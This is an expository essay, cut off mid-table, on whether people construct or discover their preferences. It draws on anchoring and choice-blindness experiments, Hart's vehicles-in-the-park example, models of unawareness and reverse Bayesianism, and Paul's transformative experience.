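In 1999, John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for surveys that ask about people's values. They accepted that people have stable values for some familiar things, but thought that people have to construct their preferences when the questions are harder, and can do this well or badly. Someone who considers several alternatives and everything that matters to her will do it better than someone who relies on the first feature she notices. Robin Gregory, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier suggested that a good interviewer should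 work like an architect, helping people build their values, rather than like an archaeologist uncovering what is already there.

Working out an answer is also different from inventing one. Few people remember what 17 × 24 is, but everyone who calculates it correctly gets 408. Suppose Leo has never considered whether he would rent a certain flat. If his feelings about rent, noise and daylight already determine the answer, he is like the bettor who has not computed a digit of π, and a logically omniscient Leo would already know it. If those feelings leave the answer open, perfect logic would not settle it. To show that people do more than calculate, an experimenter has to find that something irrelevant to their values changes their answers and continues to do so as they gain practice.

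The economist Charles Plott presented the rival view, the discovered preference hypothesis, in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to the hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need to learn what they are. Someone facing a new task acts on impulse. With practice, feedback and something at stake, her choices become stable and reflect what she wants, and eventually she also takes into account that other people are choosing rationally. Plott had already granted in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice. He thought economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much.

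The two views differ most clearly in what they imply about practice:

| Situation | If people construct preferences | If people discover preferences |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant number comes up before the first question | It changes the answer | It may change a beginner's answer |
| A person answers many similar questions | Her answers stay in line with the first one | Her answers move toward what she really wants |
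| Two groups start from different numbers | They stay apart | They end up close together |

### A price from a social security number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments that seemed to favor the view that people make up their preferences. In the first, 55 business students were shown six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars. For each product, they said whether they would buy it at that price, then named the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might lead to a real purchase.

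Psychologists call a number like this an anchor, because people's answers tend to stay near it. The table compares the average offers of the students with the lowest fifth of numbers and those with the highest fifth:

| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
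| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students with the highest numbers offered between 2.2 and 3.5 times as much as those with the lowest. Yet nearly all students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the rare wine more than the average one. They seemed to know which product they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

Ariely and his colleagues suggested that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would pay somewhere from $5 to $30 for the average wine and from $10 to $50 for the rare one, and that her number is 25. Her range does not settle whether to buy the average wine for $25, but she has to answer, and she happens to say yes. She then treats that answer as a precedent, which implies that she values the average wine at $25 or more and the rare wine at more than that. Her later answers will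 be consistent with each other, although a different number might have led to different ones.

Students might have tried to guess the products' shop prices, so the researchers next used a sound with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. In this second experiment, 132 students heard a 30-second sample. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, asked others the same question with 50 cents, and gave the rest no number. In each of nine rounds, students named the lowest payment they would accept to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. A random offer then determined whether they listened for pay, much as the roulette wheel determined whether Lichtenstein and Slovic's students sold their bets.

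Students who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. All the groups asked for more when the sound was longer. The gap between the groups had not closed by the ninth round, even though the students had a good deal of experience with the sound by then.

The third experiment used sounds ten times as long, and the anchor was the first three digits of a student's social security number, so that 678 became $6.78. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average, and those below it for $3.55. The order of the sounds mattered too:

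| Length of sound | Average price, shortest sound first | Average price, longest sound first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | $3.78 | $2.01 |
| 300 seconds | $5.56 | $3.65 |
| 600 seconds | $7.15 | $5.16 |

Each group sensibly asked for more money for longer sounds, but students who started with the shortest sound asked for nearly $2 more than the others at every length. The researchers' explanation is that students named a first price without much regard for the sound's length, then raised it if the next sound was longer and lowered it if it was shorter.

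A further experiment tested whether people follow the first number they meet or the latest. Forty-four students priced three different unpleasant sounds. For one group the anchors rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the other they fell from 90 to 50 to 10. If students had treated the numbers as information, the order should not have mattered once they had seen all three. But for the last sound, the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average and the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45, even though their latest anchors were 10 and 90 cents respectively.

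### What the number changed

Trading did not bring together the prices of people given different anchors either. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid against each other in groups of six to eight. The three lowest bidders listened to the sound and were each paid the fourth-lowest bid. The average payment was 8 cents in the groups with a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents in those with a one-dollar anchor. Bids within each group moved closer together over the nine rounds, but the gap between the two kinds of group did not close. This fits poorly with the idea that markets help people discover what they want. The agreement within each group instead fits a 2003 proposal by the economists Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden that traders simply move toward the market price.

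The results also limit what economists can learn from consistent purchases. A shopper who remembered all her earlier choices and kept to them could score a perfect 1 on Afriat's index, even if an arbitrary number had determined her first choice. Ariely and his colleagues cite Gary Becker's more extreme point, from 1962, that consumers who picked at random from whatever they could afford would still buy less of a product, on average, when its price rose.

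However, neither the anchor nor the order of the sounds affected how students ranked the sound against ten other annoyances at the end of the third experiment. These included missing a bus by a few seconds and dropping an ice cream on the floor. The students apparently had a fairly stable opinion of how unpleasant the sound was, but no settled way to turn that opinion into a price. This is much stronger evidence that people construct prices than that they construct their likes and dislikes.

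*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, by the same three researchers, is named after the boy in Mark Twain's novel who persuades his friends that whitewashing a fence is a treat. The researchers asked some students whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading and others whether they would attend if they were paid. The first group tended to offer money and the second to ask for it, and both named larger amounts for longer readings. So a question can affect whether people treat an experience as good or bad, at least when the experience is as ambiguous as amateur poetry.

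### Weaker replications

Other researchers have had trouble finding effects as large as those of 2003. In 2012, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, described four experiments with students in Los Angeles. (The abbreviations stand for "willingness to pay" and "willingness to accept".) A computer gave each student a random number from 0 to 99 in place of the social security digits. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that prices rose perfectly in step with the number, and 0 that they were unrelated to it:

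| Experiment | People | Price they named | Correlation with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, products | 55 | Highest buying price | 0.32 to 0.52 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, products | 79 | Lowest selling price | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, products | 78 | Highest buying price | Close to 0 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, products, shorter instructions | 79 | Lowest selling price | 0.00 to 0.20 |
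| Fudenberg and colleagues, lotteries | 108 | Lowest selling price | −0.08 to 0.08 |

In Fudenberg and colleagues' first experiment, students with the highest numbers asked for more money than those with the lowest for all six products. The difference was large for a financial calculator, but for the other five products, they asked for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much. The researchers concluded that the effect is real but small.

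They had changed several details, including some of the products, and worked in a laboratory instead of a classroom. The source of the number may also matter. In one experiment from an earlier study by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, a third of the participants thought a number based on their social security number was informative. In another, 57 percent thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them. These participants may have been following what they took to be a hint.

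Fudenberg and his colleagues suggest that anchors had no effect on prices for the lotteries because people are more familiar with risky choices involving money. A simpler explanation is that many students may have multiplied the prize by the chance of winning it. The median prices for 50, 25 and 10 percent chances of $100 were $50, $25 and $10, which are the expected values. For the other three lotteries, the median was within $5 of the expected value. Students who calculated their prices this way would not have needed an anchor, whether or not they had a preference to look up.

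Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the 10- to 60-second sounds. Their paper *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) reports a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. They also explained why one striking result should not persuade anyone by itself. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that an effect exists. Suppose the experiment would detect a real effect 80 percent of the time and report a false one 5 percent of the time. If it reports an effect, the probability that the effect exists becomes

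0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p)).

For a surprising effect with p = 0.1, this is 0.64. A second success would raise it to about 0.97, and a failure would lower it to about 0.27. But the calculation treats an effect as either present or absent, while the dispute about anchors is mostly about how large the effect is.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results, many of them about judgments of fact rather than prices. On average, the answers of people given high and low anchors differed by 0.825 standard deviations, which is a large effect. But the effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number and when people had money at stake, and both conditions held in the experiments with social security numbers. An earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, however, includes a new experiment with 1,968 people in which incentives did not weaken the effect.

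A plainly irrelevant number seems to change the price people name for an everyday product, but usually by less than a factor of three. This weakens the best-known evidence that people construct their preferences. It doesn't show that they have stored prices, because even if a random number doesn't change someone's answer, other things might.

### Reasons that come afterward

People can usually explain their preferences, but Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that such an explanation isn't evidence that the preference existed beforehand. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 percent of the choices.

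Shoppers explained their choice by features such as the knit or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings, and almost everyone denied that it had played a part when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no access to the causes of their choices. When asked for a reason, people offer a plausible theory of why someone would make such a choice, much as an outside observer would.

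The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the shoppers could hardly have known that position influenced their choices, because only someone comparing many shoppers could see this. Most of the shoppers who denied its influence may also have been correct. If position had made no difference, about half the shoppers would have chosen one of the two pairs on the right, but 71 percent did, so position need only have changed the choices of 21 percent. But the reasons the shoppers gave can't have been correct descriptions of the stockings, since no pair had a better knit than another.

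### Defending a choice one did not make

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden tested people's explanations more directly. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In 3 of the 15 rounds, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

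People noticed the switch immediately in only 13 percent of these rounds, and in at most 26 percent counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. In the rest, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down seconds before, and some cited features that only this face had. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with genuine ones and found no difference in how certain, detailed or emotional they were. They named the effect choice blindness.

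They have since found it in other settings:

| Year | What people chose | People | Switches they noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | The more attractive of two faces | 120 | 13% immediately, at most 26% in all |
| 2010 | The better of two jams or two teas, in a supermarket | 180 | At most about a third |
| 2013 | Answers to a survey on election issues | 162 | 22% |

Even with the most different pairs in the supermarket study, such as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, people noticed no more than half of the switches. In the election study, the researchers secretly altered people's answers to favor the opposing political coalition. Ninety-two percent of participants accepted the altered summary of their views. Afterward, 48 percent were open to voting for the other side, though some of them had been undecided from the start.

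Some participants may have noticed a switch and been too polite to mention it, although the interviews afterward gave them several chances. A bigger problem is that choice blindness could be a failure of memory. A man might prefer one face, forget which it was, and explain the photograph in his hand in good faith. When there had been no switch, people who saw a pair again usually made the same choice, so their first choices were not random. The experiments therefore show that a person can give a sincere and detailed reason for a preference he never had, but he may still have preferred the other face.

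Experiments also suggest that people can come to prefer an option because they wrongly believe they chose it. In a 2014 study, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose twice from the same pairs of faces, and secretly switched some of the photographs after the first choice. People who had accepted a switched photograph as their choice more often chose that face the second time, and they also rated it higher. In 2018, Thomas Strandberg and colleagues found that people's political attitudes moved toward answers they wrongly believed they had given. The change was larger when people had explained the false answer, and part of it remained a week later.

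These studies may overstate the change if they include only people who missed the switch, because those people may have had the weakest preferences and been the most likely to change their minds anyway. A similar problem arose much earlier in research on ordinary choices.

### Does choosing change what people like?

In 1956, the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate household articles such as a toaster and a radio. As payment, each student could choose one of two articles she had rated. When the students rated everything again, they tended to rate the chosen article higher than before and the rejected one lower, especially if the first ratings had been close. Students who received an article without choosing it showed no such pattern. Brehm explained the result with Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which a person who takes the toaster feels uncomfortable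 about the radio's good points and relieves the discomfort by thinking less of the radio.

Psychologists repeated the experiment for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) pointed out a flaw in it. Suppose Nora's liking for a toaster is always 6 and her liking for a radio is always 5, but each rating is randomly half a point too high or too low. A quarter of the time, she will rate both at 5.5. An experimenter looking for a close pair then offers her these two, and she takes the toaster because she likes it more. Her second ratings average 6 and 5, so the toaster gains half a point on average and the radio loses half a point, as Brehm would have predicted, even though her liking for them has not changed.

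Nora's choice reveals information about her liking that the first ratings missed. Brehm's comparison group does not solve this problem, because if he had assigned Nora an article regardless of her wishes, he would have given her the radio as often as the toaster, and the changes would have canceled out on average.

Chen and Risen proposed a better comparison, in which some people rate everything twice and choose only afterward. Choosing later can't have influenced the ratings, but they still moved apart in favor of the article people later chose. To measure the effect of choosing, researchers have to subtract this movement from the movement in the usual order. In 2021, Maya Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies, with about 2,200 people, that avoided the flaw with this or another method. Choosing still changed people's ratings, by about 0.4 standard deviations on average.

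One of these other methods uses choices that cannot reflect existing preferences. In a 2010 study, Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two vacation destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to read consciously, and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed meaningless symbols. The experimenters then told each person which destination she had supposedly picked, and people later rated it higher than before. The ratings did not rise when a computer made the choice. Louisa Egan and colleagues reported similar results the same year with blind choices by young children and capuchin monkeys.

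The evidence conflicts on how long such changes last. Sharot and colleagues (2012) reported that about three years later, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they had chosen. But Simon and colleagues (2008) found that preferences that had changed during a decision returned to where they started within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. They concluded that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and are not constrained by them later.

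The studies may be measuring different things. In earlier work, Simon and colleagues had people choose between two jobs and rate features such as the salary and the commute. As people approached a decision, they began to care more about the features that favored the job they would choose. A person might soon forget that she had talked herself into valuing a short commute, yet still think well of a place because she remembers choosing it. Even so, if people lose the preferences they formed so quickly, precedents can't guide later choices as firmly as Ariely and his colleagues supposed.

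### From familiar goods to unforeseen cases

None of these experiments presented people with a case they had never conceived of. The students were familiar with keyboards and chocolates. The screaming sound was new to them, but they heard a sample before naming a price, and in the choice-blindness studies people had already compared the options. The claim that people would also construct their preferences in an unforeseen case is therefore an inference from easier cases.

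It is reasonable to infer that someone who has no firm price for a keyboard is unlikely to have one for a thing she has never imagined. But novelty may not be what makes people uncertain. A farmer in 1850 who firmly believes that a body must go whole into the grave can immediately refuse to donate her heart, even though she has never imagined a transplant. A modern shopper hesitates over a keyboard because nothing she cares about determines whether it is worth $30 or $40.

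If the farmer's convictions don't settle the question, the discovered preference hypothesis doesn't help much. It was meant for people who can try an option repeatedly, see how it turns out and adjust. She can donate her heart only once, after she dies, so she can't learn from the result.

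## What can a person be said to want in a case never foreseen?

A farmer in 1850 who has to decide whether to donate her heart is in much the same position as lawmakers who must apply their rule to a new invention. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines a rule that nobody may take a vehicle into the park. The lawmakers were thinking of cars, buses and motorcycles, and they decided that peace and quiet mattered more than letting these in. They had not considered the electric toy car that a child later brings to the park.

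Hart says the lawmakers had not settled this question because they had not anticipated it. They did not know everything that people might bring to the park, which he calls "relative ignorance of fact". This also left them with a "relative indeterminacy of aim". They wanted peace in the park, but they had never weighed it against the pleasure of children with toy cars. When the case comes up, they have to choose between the two, and by choosing they make their original aim more determinate.

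A better definition of "vehicle" would not remove the difficulty. A rule against anything with a motor would have kept the toy car out, but Hart thinks the lawmakers would then have settled the matter "in the dark". He adds that unforeseen cases are less of a problem for some aims. Very few circumstances change people's minds about killing, so lawmakers prejudge little by banning it, and they can list exceptions such as self-defense in advance.

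Hart thought that most cases are clearer than the toy car, because a rule has a core of clear applications and is uncertain only at the edges. According to *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer 2008), he intended the example primarily as a response to the legal realists, who claimed that legal rules are indeterminate. Lon Fuller replied to Hart in 1958 with the case of a working military truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the lawmakers wanted to exclude it.

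On a different view, a decision about a new case reveals what someone already wanted. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined being asked to teach some children a game and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can truthfully object that he didn't mean that sort of game, even if gambling never crossed his mind when he spoke. Ronald Dworkin similarly thought that judges in hard cases should discover the rights people already have rather than invent new ones.

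Each view seems right about some cases. The parent's values ruled out gambling, but the lawmakers' values may not have settled what to do about the toy car. Telling such cases apart requires an account of what people believe and want before they have considered a case, which the standard theory has trouble providing.

### States that a person has not thought of

Savage's small worlds allow a person to leave possibilities out, but they do not represent her as having overlooked anything. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that we cannot fix this by keeping every possibility in the model and adding that she is unaware of some of them.

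Suppose that Olga is having a house built and has not foreseen that the city might forbid her driveway. (The economist Oliver Hart gave this example from the building of his own home.) Dekel and colleagues propose three conditions:

1. If Olga is unaware of a possibility, she does not know that it is the case, and she does not know that she does not know it.
2. She never knows that she is unaware of a particular possibility, though she may know that there are things she hasn't thought of.
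3. If she is unaware of a possibility, she is also unaware that she is unaware of it.

The standard model adds that she knows whatever is true in every state, which is part of logical omniscience. Let N be the claim "Olga is unaware that the city might forbid her driveway", and suppose N is true. The third condition implies that she is unaware of N, so by the first condition she doesn't know that she doesn't know N. But the second condition implies that she knows N in no state. "Olga does not know N" is therefore true in every state, so the model implies that she does know that she doesn't know N, which is a contradiction.

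Giving up this part of logical omniscience does not solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues also consider a much weaker requirement, that Olga knows obvious truths about things she is aware of, such as "if it rains, it rains". Under this requirement, a person who is unaware of even one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing. This is because the standard model treats a statement as the set of states in which it is true. "If it rains, it rains" and "if the city forbids the driveway, it forbids the driveway" are both true in every state, so Olga can't know one without knowing the other.

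They trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states as both the theorist's and the person's descriptions of how the world might be. Someone who has not thought of a possibility should have less complete descriptions than the theorist. Dekel and colleagues therefore sketch a model with additional, subjective states, in which "the city forbids the driveway" is neither true nor false. Such a state differs from an impossible world, which contains a contradiction that the person has failed to notice. Olga's picture of the world may be consistent, but it is incomplete.

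The difference matters because economists had tried to represent unawareness as a kind of faulty reasoning. Dekel and colleagues illustrate this with Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. If a man had broken in, the dog would have barked, and if a dog had broken in, the cat would have howled. Watson hears neither and concludes nothing, although the silence shows that there was no intruder. Under the model, he counts as unaware that a man might have broken in, but also as aware of exactly what he is unaware of. It seems more natural to say that he failed to draw a conclusion from the silence.

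*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that the result does not establish its claim about ordinary states, and that these states can represent two of three notions of awareness. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper accept the result and offer a more general kind of model that covers several people at once.

Unawareness, as Dekel and colleagues mean it, is easy to confuse with ignorance. A doctor decades before AIDS appeared was unaware of the disease in the sense that she did not foresee it. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she did not know. The same is true of the farmer. Anyone who asks whether she would donate her heart has to explain transplants to her, and the case is then no longer unforeseen. Her answer shows what she wants after hearing the question, which may not be what she wanted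 before.

### Keeping options open

People can also prepare for surprises without knowing what they will be. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 how such preparation might appear in their choices. He considered preferences between menus, which are sets of options from which a person will choose later.

Suppose that Paula is booking a restaurant for next week and says she prefers fish to steak. If she were sure of this, a menu with both dishes would be worth no more to her than one with only fish. But she would pay extra for the longer menu. One can explain this by supposing that she does not know what mood she will be in:

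| Mood, each with probability 1/2 | Utility of fish | Utility of steak | Utility of the better dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not very hungry | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Very hungry | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6 | 9 |

The fish menu is worth 6.5 to her and the longer menu 9. Kreps proved that an explanation of this form exists whenever a person ranks all the menus and her preferences satisfy two further conditions. The first is that a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one that it includes. The second is that if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them to a longer version of that menu makes no difference either.

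In 1992, Kreps applied this result to unforeseen cases. Paula may be unable to list any moods or events that would make her want steak, and may just feel that something could come up. The theorist can still attribute a list of states to her based on her choices, even if she foresaw none of them.

This is an ingenious way to represent a vague expectation of surprise, but it doesn't show that the expectation is vague. Someone who knows exactly which two moods she might be in would make the same choices as Paula. In the original version, different lists of states can also explain the same choices. A preference for flexibility therefore indicates that a person is unsure what she will want, but not whether she can say why.

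The options also have to be familiar. Paula knows what fish and steak are, but the farmer doesn't know what a transplant is, so she can't include one in a menu. She can save her money instead of buying a second plow, which leaves her free to buy things nobody has invented yet. That would suggest she expects to have new wants, but it wouldn't show what they are.

### When a new possibility appears

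A person who thinks of a new possibility has to fit it in among her old beliefs. Standard Bayesian updating can't do this, because it only rules possibilities out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) proposes a rule for adding them.

One of their examples is Columbus, who could consider reaching India, turning back or sinking, but not finding a new continent. To simplify, suppose that he gave reaching India a probability of 0.6 and turning back 0.4. If he now realizes that there might be a continent in the way and gives this a probability of 0.1, only 0.9 remains for the other two. Under the rule, he multiplies each of the old probabilities by 0.9:

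| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches India | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Turns back | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Finds a new continent | – | 0.10 |

India is still one and a half times as likely as turning back. If Columbus later rules out the continent, ordinary updating divides 0.54 and 0.36 by 0.9 and restores his original probabilities. This explains the name "reverse Bayesianism".

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. Suppose Columbus gives reaching India a probability of 0.6 and turning back a probability of 0.4. He is indifferent between a ticket paying 40 ducats if he reaches India and one paying 60 if he turns back, since 0.6 × 40 and 0.4 × 60 both equal 24. Neither ticket pays anything if he finds a continent, so thinking of that possibility gives him no reason to start preferring one of them. He stays indifferent only if the two probabilities keep their ratio of three to two.

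They apply the same idea to other kinds of discovery. In their model, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have. With two acts and two consequences, there are four states:

| Discovery | Example | Number of conceivable states |
|---|---|---|
| A new consequence | Columbus finds a continent | Rises from 4 to 9 |
| A new act | Enrico Fermi creates a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction | Rises from 4 to 8, as each old state splits in two |
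| A new link between an act and a consequence | Doctors in Panama learn that standing water under hospital beds helps to spread yellow fever | Stays at 4, but a state with probability 0 can become possible |

When an old state splits, its probability is divided among its parts, and the ratios between the old states again stay the same.

The rule does not determine the probability of the new possibility. Columbus could have given the continent 0.5 instead of 0.1, which would have left 0.3 for India and 0.2 for turning back. Karni and Vierø reply that Savage's theory does not determine a person's initial probabilities either. The comparison is fair, but a person still needs some other basis for judging how likely the new case is.

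### Two tenants and two tails

Philosophers have extended the rule beyond the models Karni and Vierø devised it for. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against the general version with two examples.

In one of them, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower, and you think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Because you take Bob to be the only tenant, you have a credence of 0.5 in "Bob is singing" and the same credence in "a tenant is singing". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If these credences have to keep their ratio, they must stay equal, so you have to give a probability of 0 to the new possibility that the other tenant is singing.

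Her other example is a fair British coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give "heads", "tails" and "lion" a credence of 0.5 each. Then you realize that some coins have a picture of Stonehenge instead. The example has the same structure as the one about the singer, but sensible credences change differently. If you give each new possibility 0.2, they might look like this:

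| | Original alternative | Familiar version of the other | New version of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is singing? | Landlord: 0.4 | Bob: 0.4 | Other tenant: 0.2 |
| How will the coin land? | Heads: 0.5 | Lion: 0.3 | Stonehenge: 0.2 |

Thinking of another possible tenant should make a person more confident that a tenant is singing, but thinking of a second possible design shouldn't make them more confident that a fair coin will land tails. Since the original credences were the same in both examples, no rule based only on those credences can give the right answer in both.

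Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that reverse Bayesianism is compelling under its advocates' assumptions but is not a general requirement of rationality. In their main example, you are wondering what your local cinema is showing. The film could be in French or German, and it could be a thriller or a comedy. Then you realize that the language could be easy or difficult. You know that the owner has simple tastes, so you expect easy language. Because you associate easy language with thrillers, you become more confident that the film is a thriller.

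Suppose you had thought thrillers and comedies equally likely. If you now give a probability of 0.8 to the film's language being easy, and think that 70 percent of the easy films and 20 percent of the difficult ones are thrillers, your credence in a thriller should be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.6. The ratio of your credence in a thriller to your credence in a comedy has risen from 1 to 1.5, although you have learned nothing about the cinema.

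In another of their examples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after telling you she had to work late, and you suspect an affair. Then someone suggests that the two are planning a surprise party for you. An affair now seems less likely compared with an innocent friendship, because a party would also explain what you saw.

A defender of the rule could restrict it to cases where the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson propose a restriction of this kind, which Mahtani tests on her own examples. The restricted rule allows the sensible answer about the singer, but it requires "heads" and "lion" to remain equal, so you would have to consider the coin biased toward tails.

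Another defense divides the change into two steps. If you first give the new possibility a probability of 0 and then update, the first step preserves the ratios. But Mahtani points out that ordinary updating can never raise a probability from 0. In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) instead has a person first revise her picture of what the possibilities are, then extend her credences to the new picture. In Mahtani's examples, the person would first decide whether the new possibility is an additional candidate, like the other tenant, or a subdivision of an old one, like the Stonehenge design. This reply is promising, but most of the difficulty is in the first step, which requires knowledge of the subject matter, such as flats or coins.

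de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, sees less need for a new rule. She thinks orthodox Bayesianism can treat becoming aware as learning to make finer distinctions. On such a view, you could always have had some credence in a catch-all such as "someone else is singing", which you later divide into more specific possibilities. That may be true of an ideal agent. Real people tend to give a catch-all too little weight, as the experiment with the car that would not start showed.

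Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, asks whether the usual arguments for Bayesian updating also determine how a person should revise her credences when she becomes aware of new possibilities. He finds that arguments that give the same answer for new evidence support different responses to new possibilities. Rationality alone therefore seems unlikely to determine her new credences in an unforeseen case.

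Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have attitudes toward possibilities that have never occurred to them. Discovering another tenant in Bob's flat would hardly surprise you if you were visiting for the first time and it looked like communal housing, but it would astonish you if you had stayed there many times and nobody had ever mentioned one. You hadn't considered the possibility in either case, so the difference must come from something else in you, such as a disposition to find the news plausible or incredible.

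This is convincing for the cases of the tenants and the coins, which involve only familiar things. Mahtani allows that cases involving radically new concepts may be different. The farmer may be disposed to recoil at the idea of a transplant, but that need not reflect an attitude she has had all along. She might react differently if she first heard about the person whose life it would save.

### What is the new outcome worth?

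Even an agreed probability for the new case would not be enough to determine what a person should do. Karni and Vierø assume that discoveries do not change how a person ranks gambles over the old consequences. Her utilities for those consequences therefore stay the same, but the utility of a new consequence can be any number.

The effect of this gap depends on how likely the new case is. Suppose Columbus assigns a utility of 10 to reaching India, 0 to turning back, and 4 to staying at home. Before he thinks of the continent, sailing has an expected utility of 6. If he then gives the continent a probability of 0.1 and a utility of u, sailing is worth 5.4 + 0.1u, which is more than staying at home as long as u is above −14. He can reasonably sail without knowing much about what a continent would be worth to him. If he gives the continent a probability of 0.5, sailing is worth 3 + 0.5u, so he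 should sail only if u is above 2, and nothing in the model provides the value of u.

In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) describe people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. Their model uses these people's choices to derive how likely they think such a discovery is and what utility they assign to it. This can capture whether someone looks forward to the unknown or dreads it. But that general attitude doesn't determine how they should value a particular discovery once they have made it.

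A discovery may even seem to overturn old preferences. Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Change*, describe a woman who would rather eat fish than soup. One day she enjoys a soup that contains turmeric, a spice she had never heard of, and from then on she prefers soup with turmeric to fish. Cadilhac and colleagues conclude that she has revised her old preferences as well as adding to them. Karni and Vierø could answer that she still prefers fish to the kind of soup she knew before, and that soup with turmeric is a new consequence. Both descriptions fit her choices, but the second implies that her original preference for fish over "soup" was never about soup in general, and she could hardly have known that at the time.

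The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can lack a utility even for a possibility they have considered at length. Some experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning nobody can know what they are like without having them. Some are also personally transformative, because they change what a person cares about most. Paul's examples include having a first child and becoming a vampire.

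Paul's argument concerns people who want to choose according to what their lives would be like. To compare expected utilities, a woman deciding whether to have a child has to assign a value to being a parent. Paul argues that this value depends on what being a parent is like for her, which she can't know in advance, so she can't make the decision rationally in the usual way. Paul suggests that she choose instead by asking whether she wants to discover what that life is like and who she would become.

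Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa replied in 2015 that people can form reasonable expectations about experiences they have never had, using evidence such as the testimony of others. Pettigrew fits this into decision theory by treating the utility itself as uncertain. If the woman thinks it equally likely that being a parent would be worth 20 or −4 to her, its expected utility is 8. She should then have a child if her life without one would be worth only 5, and she does not need to imagine what being a parent is like to work this out.

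Paul objects that a person who decides in this way lets statistics about others replace her own point of view on how to live. This objection seems too strong, because people rely on others' reports when they choose a career or a medical treatment, and the choice can still be their own. The reply from testimony shows that a person can choose rationally without knowing what an experience is like.

It works less well when what a person cares about changes. Suppose that the woman now values her freedom to travel far more than family life, and that nearly all parents who once felt as she does are glad they had children. She can infer from their reports that she would probably be glad too if she had children, but not whether she should give more weight to her present values or her later ones. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person should combine the utilities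 of her past, present and future selves. But she still has to decide how much weight to give each self, and her present preferences may not settle that.

The farmer, by contrast, can be fairly sure what donating would be like for her once someone has explained transplants, since she will be dead by then. But she has no view about how much that use of her body matters compared with other things she values.

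### Invention or extrapolation?

One way to tell whether a person has discovered a preference or made one up is to ask whether her earlier commitments permitted the opposite verdict equally well. She has extrapolated from what she already wanted if they permitted only one verdict, but at least part of her preference is new if they permitted both.

Numbers make the test easier to see. Suppose that a town council judges requests to use the park by the noise they cause and the pleasure they give. Let w be the amount of pleasure that the council would give up to avoid one unit of noise. It bans something if w times the noise is greater than the pleasure. Its past decisions put limits on w:

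| Request | Noise | Pleasure | Decision | What the decision requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycles | 10 | 4 | Banned | w is above 0.4 |
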